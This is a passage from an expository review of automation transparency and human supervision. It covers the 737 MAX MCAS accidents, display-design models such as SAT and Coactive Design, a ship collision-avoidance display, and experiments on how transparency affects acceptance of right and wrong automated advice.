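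Pilots also had no description of MCAS. On 30 March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual and training material, a few hours after its senior managers had approved the more powerful version. The FAA official who agreed did not know about that version. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later told the committee that the aim was to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without burdening them with system details. This reason has some merit, because nobody can use a manual that contains everything. But the committee also found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as new could mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system.

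The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and Boeing disputes part of it. Boeing says it told the FAA about MCAS repeatedly and by name. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information, but found that it came piecemeal and that FAA staff never saw all of it. Either way, the pilots who had to supervise MCAS in flight did not know it existed.

Boeing once planned a warning light for MCAS but dropped it. The light would have come on only if MCAS failed to act when needed. It would not have shown pilots that MCAS was acting, or that it was acting on a bad reading.

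### What the crews saw

*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, traces flight 610 from the pilots' point of view and concludes that the confusion began before MCAS activated. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column started to shake, warning of an imminent stall, and it kept shaking throughout the flight. Seconds after liftoff, alerts showed that the left and right instruments were showing different airspeeds and altitudes.

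On a 737, each side of the cockpit has its own sensors, computers and displays. When the two sides disagree, the crew must work out which is right, and they need a third source to do that. The captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which would have helped them find the good instruments. The first officer had trouble locating it, and there is no sign that they completed it. One bad sensor on the left side caused all the warnings, but nothing in the cockpit identified it.

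The aircraft was climbing, so the crew carried on with normal procedures and raised the flaps. They did not know that this would allow MCAS to act. When the nose went down, the captain lowered the flaps a little and corrected the stabiliser with a thumb switch on the column. If the flaps had stayed there, MCAS would not have acted again and the aircraft could have landed safely, but somebody raised them again.

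A pilot's natural response to a falling nose is to pull back on the column. On the 737, pulling back also stops the electric motor that moves the stabiliser if the autopilot is wrongly driving the nose down. But Boeing disabled that cut-off while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work when the pilot was pulling back. Barshi and colleagues note that the designers could predict completely when pulling back would stop the motor, but the result would look random to a pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabiliser. They suggest that formal models could have exposed the conflict during design.

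The captain countered MCAS 21 times with the thumb switch without mentioning it. Then he handed control to the first officer, perhaps to prepare for the landing or to look for the fault. The first officer did not counter MCAS enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat a false MCAS activation like any other runaway stabiliser and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing also did not test how pilots would cope with the other warnings that a failed sensor sets off at the same time. On flight 610, the nose-down movement was one of several strange events, whereas in the simulator it was the only problem to solve.

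### Would access to the sources have saved them?

The day before the crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on its way to Jakarta, and pilots who did not know about MCAS landed it safely. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat, who had nothing else to do, recognised that the stabiliser was moving when it should not and told the crew to cut power to its motor with two switches. Even with this help, the crew did not find the cause. The captain logged the airspeed and altitude warnings but left out the stabiliser and the switches, so the next crew did not learn of the remedy. The House committee thinks a working disagreement alert might have led the mechanics to the sensor before flight 610 took off. If so, the mechanics needed to see the system's information sources more than the pilots did.

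The second crash casts doubt on whether telling pilots about MCAS would have been enough. After the first crash, Boeing sent airlines a description of it, and Barshi and colleagues write that the Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about MCAS and how to disable it. According to the Ethiopian investigators, the crew switched off the stabiliser motor but then could not move the stabiliser by hand. The motor later regained power, and MCAS pushed the nose down one last time. The flight lasted six minutes. Knowing about MCAS may have helped the crew identify the problem, but they still lacked the time or strength to solve it.

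*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, a later journal article, calls the case "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency". It was at least as much a failure to cross-check. If MCAS had compared the two sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed, it would not have pushed either aircraft into a dive, even if no pilot had known it existed. Boeing changed it to use both sensors after the crashes. Access to the sources mattered so much because the software lacked this protection and pilots had to compensate. The disagreement alert and the description of MCAS would have been far more useful to them together, because they could have learned from the alert that a sensor was wrong and from the description that MCAS would still act on its readings.

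### Hidden automation that works

Supervisors don't need to see everything an automated system does. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, treat MCAS as automation that was hidden by design, but warn against concluding that such designs are always wrong. Their counterexample is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, to bring it back to the direction the driver is steering. It does this without asking the driver and, by the estimates they cite, saves thousands of lives worldwide each year. Showing drivers the wheel speeds during a skid would only distract them.

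Stability control and MCAS both act in rare emergencies, faster than a person could, and both rely on sensors that can fail. They differ in how they respond to a failure. Stability control compares several measurements, including the steering angle, the speed of each wheel and the rate at which the car is turning. If these conflict, it can switch itself off and light a warning lamp. The driver then has an ordinary car without stability control and can drive it home without knowing which sensor broke. When the MCAS sensor failed, the software kept acting, and the pilots had to diagnose the problem and stop it within seconds.

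Hiding automation is therefore reasonable when it can detect its own faults and when people can already handle the situation its failure would leave them in. It also needs thorough testing by somebody who can inspect its inner workings, since the user will not be checking it. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that MCAS might have been safe as a hidden system if it had required consistent readings from several sensors. That seems plausible, though more sensors do not help if the same fault, such as a blockage by ice, affects them all.

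Even stability control is not completely hidden. Apart from the fault lamp, many cars flash a light when the system is working. The driver learns from it that the road is slippery, which the system would otherwise mask by correcting for it so well.

### Reviewing the basis of medical recommendations

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from US regulation as a medical device. One condition is that they can independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. In effect, clinicians do some of the checking that the regulator would otherwise do. If software does not meet this condition, the Food and Drug Administration may regulate it as a device.

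The FDA issued guidance on this condition in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The condition is in the statute, so the FDA can interpret it but not remove it. The 2022 version recommends that developers state in plain language which inputs the software needs, how its logic works, and what data they used to develop and test it. It also recommends that the software point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data for each patient.

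Suppose a program recommends a drug at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and a nurse has entered a patient's weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms. The program then recommends 1,540 milligrams instead of 700. A doctor who sees only the dose may not notice the error, particularly if the usual range is wide. A second program that reads the same record will recommend the same dose. But if the screen shows "weight: 154 kg" next to the dose, a doctor who has just met a slim patient will probably spot the mistake. The doctor can do this without repeating the calculation, because seeing the patient gives evidence of the weight that doesn't depend on the record.

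The legal condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, which does not ensure that they will. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have plotted the Loran-C position at any time but did not. The FDA's guidance treats software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption, because a clinician who must act at once has little chance to consider anything but the recommendation.

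## What to show the supervisor

The doctor checking a drug dose needs to see only one more number, the patient's weight. A ship's collision-avoidance software uses far more information, including the position, course and speed of every vessel it has detected, the collision regulations, the room the ship has to turn and the state of its sensors. A navigator who had to read all of this would have little time left to judge the manoeuvre, so designers must choose what to display. They can use several models to help them choose, most of which come from research on military robots.

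### The SAT model

The best-known model is Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT), from the US Army Research Laboratory. An agent here is a robot or program that pursues goals with some independence. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts what a display can show about an agent into three levels, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The levels roughly match the questions Earl Wiener heard in cockpits: what is it doing, why, and what will it do next?

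| Level | What the display shows | Example from displays for unmanned vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | A dashed line marks a proposed route and becomes solid once the operator confirms it |
| 2. Reasoning | The reasons for the plan and the constraints on it | A vehicle's icon is larger the sooner it can arrive, and its opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task |
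| 3. Outcomes | Predicted results, the chance of success and the uncertainty | A wide margin around a projected path means that the vehicle may not follow it exactly |

Kilgore and Voshell proposed the icons in the second row. If a planning program sends a distant vehicle instead of a nearer one, an operator who sees only the route may think this is a mistake. With the icons, the operator can see at a glance that the nearer vehicle lacks the right equipment.

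In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but the SAT levels are separate kinds of information, and a display can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. A navigator with a minute to decide might look at the planned turn and the expected passing distance, and read the reasons later.

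According to Chen and colleagues, more transparency about an unreliable system should make people trust it less. They want a display to reduce both misuse and disuse.

Level 3 is difficult to display because people are bad at reading probabilities. An improvement from a 95% to a 99% chance of success looks small, but it cuts failures from five in a hundred to one. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend showing graphics or ranges instead of bare numbers, and giving users special training. They also recommend that military displays give the chance of success rather than failure, because people take bigger risks when they are trying to avoid a loss. That advice is questionable for a supervisor whose job is to catch errors, since "95% success" may draw attention away from the 5% of cases that need it.

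The definitions of the three levels do not mention the system's information sources. Chen and colleagues include these sources in one of their examples, a planner for several unmanned vehicles, where they put sensor feeds and weather reports at level 1 and the reliability of those sources at level 3. A designer who follows only the definitions could meet all three without showing the supervisor any of the data behind the plan.

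### Criticism of SAT

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), by SAT's developers, reviews three research programmes that used the model. One studied a robotic mule that carries supplies for soldiers, another a program that suggests route changes for a convoy, and the third a program that plans how unmanned vehicles should defend a base. Participants generally understood the mule better, and chose better between the base-defence planner's suggestions, when the display included all three levels. The convoy results were mixed. The paper concludes that SAT remains an effective tool for helping people understand an agent and trust it to the right degree.

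Skraaning and colleagues looked at much the same experiments in 2020 and thought it "premature" to accept either that the displays in them follow the SAT model (verification) or that such displays improve performance as the model predicts (validation). They found that designers had assigned information to the model's levels inconsistently, both between studies and within single displays. If so, even a clear experimental result is weak evidence for or against the model.

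The 2018 article's descriptions of the displays support this criticism. In the mule experiment, the level 1 display included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which belongs at level 2 by the 2014 definition. The display labelled as having all three levels included uncertainty in the first planner experiment, but not in the second or in the mule experiment, where the researchers added uncertainty as a fourth step. The layout of the planner's display also changed, from a pie chart to a sliding bar below the map. The 2014 report itself lists an agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3.

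Skraaning and colleagues also point out that all the tests were in military settings, and call for comparisons with a baseline display. An earlier review, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), found no clear answer to how much information to show or what type.

Different tasks may need different screens, so the contents of a SAT level can reasonably vary when designers use SAT as a checklist for whether a display covers actions, reasons and outcomes. But most of the experiments add the levels one at a time and compare the results, which works only if a level means the same thing every time. Until it does, a finding that "level 3" helped in one experiment is weak evidence that another designer's level 3 will help.

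### Lyons's model

Joseph Lyons, of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, proposed a longer list a year before SAT. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, argues that people who work with a robot need to understand four things about it:

- its purpose and general priorities, including whether and when it may override a person
- its current task, its progress and its limitations
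- how it analyses information to reach decisions
- what it has registered about its surroundings, such as terrain, weather and threats

Suppose a search-and-rescue drone hovers over one spot for several minutes. If the display shows that it is checking a victim for signs of life, the supervisor can leave it alone. If the display shows that it is returning to base, something is probably wrong. The drone's movements are the same in both cases, so the supervisor can recognise the error only by comparing them with the drone's current task.

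Lyons's third item covers the information sources that SAT's definitions omit. In one example, a robot combines satellite images with data from ground sensors to locate the emergency zones. A supervisor who hears that the ground sensors have been compromised can steer the robot manually, but only if they know that the robot relies on those sensors.

Some of this information can be left off the screen. Lyons suggests that training can teach people the robot's purpose and method of analysis, and warns that a display with too much information may confuse them. A sensible division is to cover information that stays the same in training and use the display for information that changes.

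Lyons also wants the robot to show what information it has about the people it works with. This includes the division of labour, meaning which tasks are the robot's, which are the human's, and how much the robot may currently do without human approval. Showing this would help with mode confusion, since a supervisor who is mistaken about the system's mode is often also mistaken about who is controlling what.

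The other part is the supervisor's own condition. Some cars already look for signs of fatigue in the driver, and Lyons imagines robots that detect overload or distress and offer to take on more of the work. Such a system should show its estimate of the person's state, because it may act on that estimate. Suppose a ship's software detects from a camera that the navigator seems drowsy, and stops asking for approval of small course changes. A navigator who doesn't know this will think the ship still can't turn without their consent. The estimate may also be wrong, and only the navigator can correct it.

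Lyons's paper is a proposal and tests no display. The 2018 version of SAT adopts the idea of a shared division of labour and lets the human also tell the agent about goals and reasons. For example, an agent might plan a route around three constraints without having an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. An operator who can see the constraints can tell the agent to ignore that one.

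### Observable, predictable and directable

SAT and Lyons's model deal mainly with what the supervisor sees. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) treats the display and the controls as a single problem. It requires that people and robots working together be observable, predictable and directable. A partner is observable if others can see the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the task and its surroundings, predictable if others can rely on its actions when they plan their own, and directable if others can change what it does by a command, a suggestion or a warning. The earlier *How to make automated systems team players* named observability and directability as the two basic requirements.

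Johnson and colleagues want only enough of each of the three to support the help that the partners can actually give one another. They work this out with a table in which the designer records, for each step of a task, what the step requires, how well the robot can do it alone, and whether a person could help.

A robot that can steer around obstacles may not always judge correctly which ones it could drive over. A person could make that judgement from a picture. So the person must see the obstacle (observability), the robot must always ask before it proceeds (predictability), and the answer must change the robot's path (directability). In the earlier work that supplied this example, Terrence Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

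The same table can show what to leave out. In 2013, Johnson's team entered the Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which people remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The organisers delayed all communication by at least half a second. With that delay, an operator could not help the robot keep its balance, so the team concentrated on making the walking software reliable.

The team at first automated too much of another task, picking up a hose. It recorded a successful sequence of movements and had the robot replay it. This failed repeatedly, because the robot could not check whether it had grasped the hose, and the operator had no chance to check either. The team then made the robot replay the sequence one step at a time and display each step in advance. The operator could now foresee a bad grasp, but could only abort and record a new sequence. In the final version, the operator could also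 change, repeat or skip a step.

The team used about 50 of these recorded sequences in its five competition runs at the hose task, and half of the sequences ran without any intervention. Eight failed to achieve their purpose, but the operator recovered each time. The team won the competition with 52 points to the runner-up's 39, but the teams differed in many other ways, so the win is weak evidence for the method. The three versions of the hose software are better evidence because one team tried them on the same task, though not in a controlled experiment.

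### A display for supervising a ship

Van de Merwe and colleagues made this kind of selection when they designed a ship display. They first studied navigators' work, using sources that included interviews with navigators, observations on the bridge, procedures, the collision regulations and case studies (van de Merwe, 2023). From these they worked out a navigator's goals, decisions and tasks, and the information each one requires. They did the same for a person who only supervises, and experts checked the results in workshops. Researchers call this method cognitive task analysis.

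The analysis produced a list of the information a supervisor might need, but did not establish how much of it to show at once. Van de Merwe and colleagues organised the list using a standard model that divides information processing into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The last stage involves no further reasoning, which left three layers to display.

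The software works from inputs to a decision, but the display starts with the decision. Van de Merwe and colleagues reason that a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all, and only then may want to know why it chose this manoeuvre. Each further layer goes one stage back. For the head-on encounter with the 12-degree turn, the layers look like this:

| Layer | What appears on the radar display | What the navigator can check with it |
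|---|---|---|
| Decision and planned manoeuvre | The planned track for the next 18 minutes, the label "GW" for give-way, and the present and next actions, including speed | Whether the turn follows the rules and keeps clear of other ships |
| Analysis | The ship on a collision course in red, and another that matters during the turn in orange; labels for the type of encounter and vessel; a marker showing where the ship can manoeuvre in the next six minutes; the factors behind the choice of safe speed | Whether the software has judged the encounter correctly and considered the right ships |
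| Inputs | A green circle around every target, with a first classification of each; the status of the sensors | Whether the software has found every vessel, and whether its sensors are working |

The lower layers reveal errors that the decision alone would hide. Suppose in a different encounter, a ship is crossing from the left, and the software decides to hold course. This would be correct if the other ship were an ordinary motor vessel, which would have to give way. But the other ship is refuelling and cannot manoeuvre freely, so the supervised ship should keep clear of it. The planned track looks reasonable, but the navigator can see in the analysis layer that the software has labelled the other ship "MV", for motor vessel, and has therefore applied the wrong rule.

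The input layer helps the navigator catch mistakes from an earlier stage, when the software detects vessels. A radar echo without a green circle suggests that the software has missed one. But if the radar does not pick up a boat, the display will show neither an echo nor a circle, and the navigator will need a camera or a lookout to find it.

The layers do not match SAT's levels exactly. Predictions, which SAT puts at level 3, appear in the first layer as the planned track and in the second as the risk of collision. The inputs have their own layer. This arrangement seems better than SAT's for catching errors, because it follows the stages by which a bad reading leads to a bad decision, so a navigator who doubts a manoeuvre can trace it back one stage at a time.

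Van de Merwe and colleagues tested the design in a workshop with two licensed navigators, who had 5 and 19 years of experience. The navigators talked through five traffic situations, explaining how they thought the system would resolve each one, not how they would do it themselves. This was a good way to find confusing symbols, and the designers used the comments to revise the display. None of the situations included bad weather or technical failures, so the workshop could not show whether the sensor readings would help a navigator notice a sensor that had stopped working. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues later ran an experiment with 34 navigators, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*.

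## What experiments find about transparency and performance

To test whether a display helps people supervise better, researchers give them an automated adviser that is sometimes wrong, vary how much of its reasoning they can see, and count how often they accept its right and wrong advice. Having two navigators talk through a display can show designers which symbols are confusing, but it doesn't show whether the display improves supervision.

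### Scoring a supervisor's decisions

Suppose a collision-avoidance system makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. With the old display, the navigator accepts 72 of the right ones (a hit rate of 0.90) and rejects 12 of the wrong ones (a correct rejection rate of 0.60). A new display raises the hit rate to 0.95 and leaves the correct rejection rate unchanged.

| Measure | Old display | New display |
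|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 88 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.90 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.51 | −0.70 |

Sensitivity and response bias come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the navigator some impression of how sound it is, and that the navigator accepts those above a certain threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make, in standard deviations. Response bias is the position of the threshold, and a negative value means that the navigator leans towards agreeing. If H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong advice that the navigator accepts, then:

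d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With the old display, F is 0.40, so d′ = 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53.

With the new display, the navigator makes four more correct decisions, all by accepting good advice, and is better at telling right advice from wrong. These decisions matter because rejecting a necessary turn can be dangerous too. However, the navigator still accepts 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations, the same number as before.

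The improved sensitivity could have helped the navigator catch more errors. If the navigator's bias had stayed at −0.51, a sensitivity of 1.90 would have given a hit rate of about 0.93 and a correct rejection rate of about 0.67. The navigator would then have caught 13 errors instead of 12, with about the same number of correct decisions overall. Instead, the navigator became more inclined to agree, so the improvement only helped with accepting good advice.

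### The uninhabited-vehicle experiments

A group at the University of Western Australia has found this pattern repeatedly. In its experiments, participants choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to search an area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel and how easily others can spot it, and the importance of each score changes between missions. Symbols on a map mark conditions such as rain, which change a vehicle's scores only if they lie on its path. A program called the Recommender uses this information to suggest a vehicle. The participant accepts the suggestion or picks the other vehicle, and then learns which was right.

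The Recommender makes mistakes by leaving out a condition or miscalculating its effect. A low-transparency display shows only how much weight it gives each score. A high-transparency display also shows which vehicle it rates as better on each score, and has bar charts of the conditions it included and the amount it added or subtracted for each.

Suppose travel time matters most, and the first vehicle needs 30 minutes while the second needs 35. Rain on the first vehicle's path adds 10 minutes, but the Recommender does not account for it and suggests the first vehicle. On the high-transparency display, that vehicle's bar shows 30 minutes and no rain symbol, so anyone who compares the bar with the map can find the mistake.

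Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students each complete 200 missions, half with each display. The Recommender was right 75% of the time.

| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
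| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The extra information led the students to make about four more correct decisions per hundred, nearly all by accepting good advice. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the Recommender more.

The same students had chosen correctly about 83% of the time in 20 practice missions without the Recommender. With the low-transparency display, they were faster but no more accurate. The comparison is rough because there were only 20 practice missions, but it suggests that the Recommender improved the students' accuracy only when they could see its calculations.

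*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments by the same group, including two new ones. On average, high transparency raised the hit rate and sensitivity, made decisions faster and increased the tendency to agree. It did not improve the correct rejection rate.

In the two new experiments, with 73 and 88 students, the effect on the hit rate was Cohen's d = 0.43 and 0.46. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, and is unrelated to d′, the measure of sensitivity. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Sensitivity did not improve significantly overall in either experiment. In the first third of the second experiment, students with the high-transparency display did no better than those with the low-transparency one. In the last third, they had clearly higher sensitivity (d = 0.60), so people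 may need practice before the display helps.

Pooling experiments from one laboratory gives a more precise answer for that laboratory's task, but does not show whether the answer holds elsewhere. Results vary even on this kind of task. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which more transparency lowered both the correct rejection rate and sensitivity.

### Why wrong advice still gets through

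The high-transparency display contains what participants need to catch the Recommender's mistakes, but it also makes agreeing easy. For each score, a green outline marks the vehicle the Recommender rates higher. Glancing at three outlines is quicker than comparing each bar with the map, but the outlines come from the same calculation as the recommendation. If the Recommender does not account for the rain, the travel-time outline will mark the wrong vehicle. The outlines then seem to confirm the advice, as the two position estimates on the *Royal Majesty* seemed to confirm each other.

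This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the experiments did not record where people looked. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) fits it, having found that more transparency made people check the automation less, without making their decisions more accurate.

An adviser's reliability also affects whether people accept its good advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested 193 people with a Recommender that was reliable 65% or 90% of the time. Those who saw only its final scores accepted less of its good advice when it was 65% reliable. Those who also saw how it calculated the scores accepted good advice equally often at both reliability levels, so the extra detail prevented disuse.

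Showing the calculations did not prevent misuse. People who saw them rejected 76% of wrong advice from the unreliable Recommender but only 65% from the reliable one, as Endsley's automation conundrum would predict. These percentages are rough because each person with the reliable version received at most 12 wrong recommendations.

The Western Australian group has tried several ways to make people read the information more carefully. One was to let them request the extra detail, because people might read information more thoroughly when they have asked for it. Tatasciore and colleagues found in 2025 that participants requested it on about 41% of missions, and 33 of the 161 never did. Participants requested it more often for missions they thought difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display.

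In the 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues gave about half of the students a confidence label with each recommendation. The students knew that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. They rejected more wrong advice when the label was lower (74% versus 64%), but they also rejected more good advice. The labels changed how readily the students agreed, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Overall, students with labels scored no better than those without.

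*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes an experiment in which the system told people whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully, but this did not make their decisions more accurate. Raising the stakes has had mixed results. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues found that people checked more and rejected more wrong advice on high-risk missions, but the 2025 experiment found no such effect with the same kind of financial penalty.

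Checking an automated system also takes time. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes an experiment in which people had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Transparency improved accuracy but did not make up for the loss that time pressure caused.

### Showing information without a recommendation

People may check too little because they already have an answer in front of them. If so, a designer could show the same information but leave out the recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* with 142 students, who did half of their missions with recommendations and half without. One group saw no extra information, another saw the system's final scores, and a third also saw how the system had calculated them.

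Recommendations raised students' accuracy from 85% to 89%. The system's recommendations were right 82.5% of the time, so students and the system together did better than either alone. With both a recommendation and extra information, students chose correctly 91% of the time.

Students who saw extra information also had to judge whether it was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. This is consistent with the idea that people examine information less closely when they have a recommendation, but the difference is tiny. On this task, removing recommendations would have lost far more accuracy than it gained.

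Gegoff and colleagues report that extra information improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it. The evidence for this is weak because, although the benefit was statistically significant only with recommendations, it did not differ significantly from the benefit without them.

In the experiment, more information did not always mean more work. Students who saw only the final scores took 19.9 seconds on average to reach a correct decision, while those who also saw the calculation took 15.7 seconds and reported less workload. Students have to redo the sum to check a final score, but if they can see the parts, they only have to look for one that is missing or wrong. Students with no extra information were fastest, at 14.2 seconds. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that simple graphics also help, and that the text explanations in some other experiments may have added to people's workload.

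### Planners and convoys

Two experiments with the base-defence planner, one of the programs that SAT's developers studied, were more encouraging about whether transparency helps people catch errors. Mercado and colleagues (2016) found that with more transparency, people accepted more of the planner's right proposals and rejected more of its wrong ones. Stowers and colleagues (2020) also found more correct responses with more transparency.

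These results show that disclosure can help people catch errors, and that the Western Australian pattern does not always hold. It is unclear which feature made the difference, because the tasks, displays and kinds of error all differed.

More disclosure can also make people worse at catching errors. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had people supervise a convoy of three vehicles with help from a program that suggested route changes. They measured complacency by counting how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. In their first experiment, people had information only about the convoy's current route. Seeing the program's reasons made them less complacent, but adding an ambiguous piece of information made them more complacent again. Their performance also fell, and their trust matched the program's reliability less well.

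This could happen, for example, if a program suggests leaving the main road because of a roadblock and the display adds that the report is two hours old. The supervisor has a reason to doubt the suggestion but cannot check whether the roadblock is still there, and the easiest response to that doubt is to accept the suggestion. A supervisor with a camera at the roadblock could check.

In Wright and colleagues' second experiment, people also had information about the alternative route. Access to the program's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Wright and colleagues conclude that more information about the surroundings may offset some of the harm from confusing explanations. This supports giving supervisors access to information sources as well as the program's reasons, although here the reasons seem to have added little once people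 had the other information.

Bhaskara noted in the 2017 review that the highest level of transparency did not always give the best results. An experiment that only adds one level after another cannot show whether people had too much information or the wrong kind.

### Licensed nuclear operators and Army aviators

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power station simulator. The first two were about automation that controls individual components, such as a controller that regulates a valve or an interlock that prevents a pump from starting in unsafe conditions. The transparent displays showed the automation's activity next to the components it controlled. Crews also had special displays for following the controllers in detail, and some received spoken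 messages about what the automation was doing.

According to a summary by van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with transparent automation responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations in the process, achieved more of their goals and found the task less complex. In the second experiment, operators reported better situation awareness when the messages included both what equipment had failed and why, but not when they included only what had failed.

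In the third experiment, an automatic agent carried out the procedures for starting up the whole plant, and the crew monitored it. Two extra displays showed the agent's current step, its past and planned actions, and any alerts. These displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or the achievement of goals. Crews with the displays noticed fewer process deviations and checked system information less often.

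The third experiment most closely resembles the supervision of modern autonomous systems, so its result is worrying. But it changed two things at once. The automation had a much larger role than before, and the information about it appeared on separate screens instead of next to the equipment. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews may not have been able to attend to both the agent and the plant, and that the new screens may have drawn their eyes away from the process. If so, a better layout might restore some of the benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the transparency principle to agents.

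*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 24 qualified Army aviators did several simulated cockpit tasks at once, with automation that could take over some of them. Displays that showed the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload. When the displays hid this information, the aviators understood the situation better and were better at predicting what would come next. Their understanding was also better when they could choose whether to hand over a task than when the system took it.

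Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the details by default and showing them at selected moments or on request. This advice suits a pilot who is busy with other work and needs the automation mainly to reduce that workload. It is less convincing for a supervisor whose main job is to judge the automation, because the experiment measured workload, awareness and trust but not how often pilots caught wrong advice.

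### Why the reviews disagree

Three attempts to combine the evidence have reached quite different conclusions. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found a promising overall trend, though it depended on the task. When people responded to proposals, transparency generally made their decisions more accurate without adding workload. When they supervised automation and could intervene, the results leaned towards better performance. When they only monitored it, there was no clear pattern. The review compares the results in words because many of the studies didn't report enough statistics to combine them numerically.

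*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) statistically combined results from both normal operation and automation failures, and its findings were more positive. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), it found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and that people also depended more on the automation.

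Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, a human factors researcher, reached a much more sceptical conclusion in a University of Toronto doctoral thesis, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*. Rajabiyazdi combined ten comparable studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect, because ten studies that vary a lot could miss a fair-sized average benefit.

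The first reason the analyses disagree is that some combined more varied studies than others. Sargent and colleagues covered 81 studies, in which transparency could mean showing people the raw data, giving them confidence ratings or explaining the algorithm beforehand. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) included 46 experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, and grouped them by how many more types of information they disclosed than a control group received. One comparison covered experiments that disclosed one more type, and others covered those that disclosed two or more. This separates unlike experiments but leaves few in each comparison, so the averages are less certain.

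A second reason is what counts as better performance. Overall accuracy can rise even if people become worse at catching errors, so a gain in accuracy that comes with greater dependence does not prove that supervision has improved. In the example of 100 recommendations, suppose a new display only makes the navigator more inclined to agree. If the hit rate rises from 0.90 to 0.95 while sensitivity stays at 1.53, the correct rejection rate falls from 0.60 to about 0.46. The navigator then catches three fewer errors but makes 85 correct decisions instead of 84.

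Designers also need to know how much the effect of transparency varies between systems. Suppose ten studies have an average effect of d = 0.3, but the true effect varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.4. With studies of ordinary size, the average might lie between about 0 and 0.6, while the effect in the next system could lie between about −0.7 and 1.3, a range called the prediction interval. Transparency would then improve performance in most systems and substantially harm it in some. Such variation would explain why competent researchers keep getting opposite results, and it is a good reason to test each display before relying on it.

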